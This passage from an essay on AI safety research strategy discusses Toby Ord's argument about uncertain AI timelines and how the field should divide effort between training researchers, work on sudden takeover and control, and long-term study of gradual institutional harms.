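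At the time, the median expert in a survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so Ord was planning for 25 years or more. A field that grows by 20% a year is about 95 times larger after 25 years, 13 times after 14 years, and only 1.7 times after three. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, the field has little time to grow, and researchers who focus on sudden takeover should mostly work on the problem directly rather than train others. Training new researchers is still worthwhile if Erdil's date of 2040 is right.

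In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to know which AI timelines are right, and that this uncertainty matters even more for the field's portfolio of work than for any one person's plans. Different people can prepare for different timelines. An engineer who understands how models are trained might work on control as though superhuman AI were two years away, while a labour economist studies how professions lose their skills over 15 years. Having every researcher split their week 80:20 between the two kinds of risk would waste their expertise.

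Ord's case for general preparation applies more strongly to gradual risks than to sudden ones because gradual risks are still so poorly understood. Researchers do not yet know which harms compound, so elaborate remedies built now could easily address the wrong problem. Ord made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, and a study that followed the same organisations over time would show this. The study needs to start now because its baseline disappears as people come to rely on AI. Training people who know both AI and the institutions it is changing would also help, since they would remain useful whichever harm turned out to be serious.
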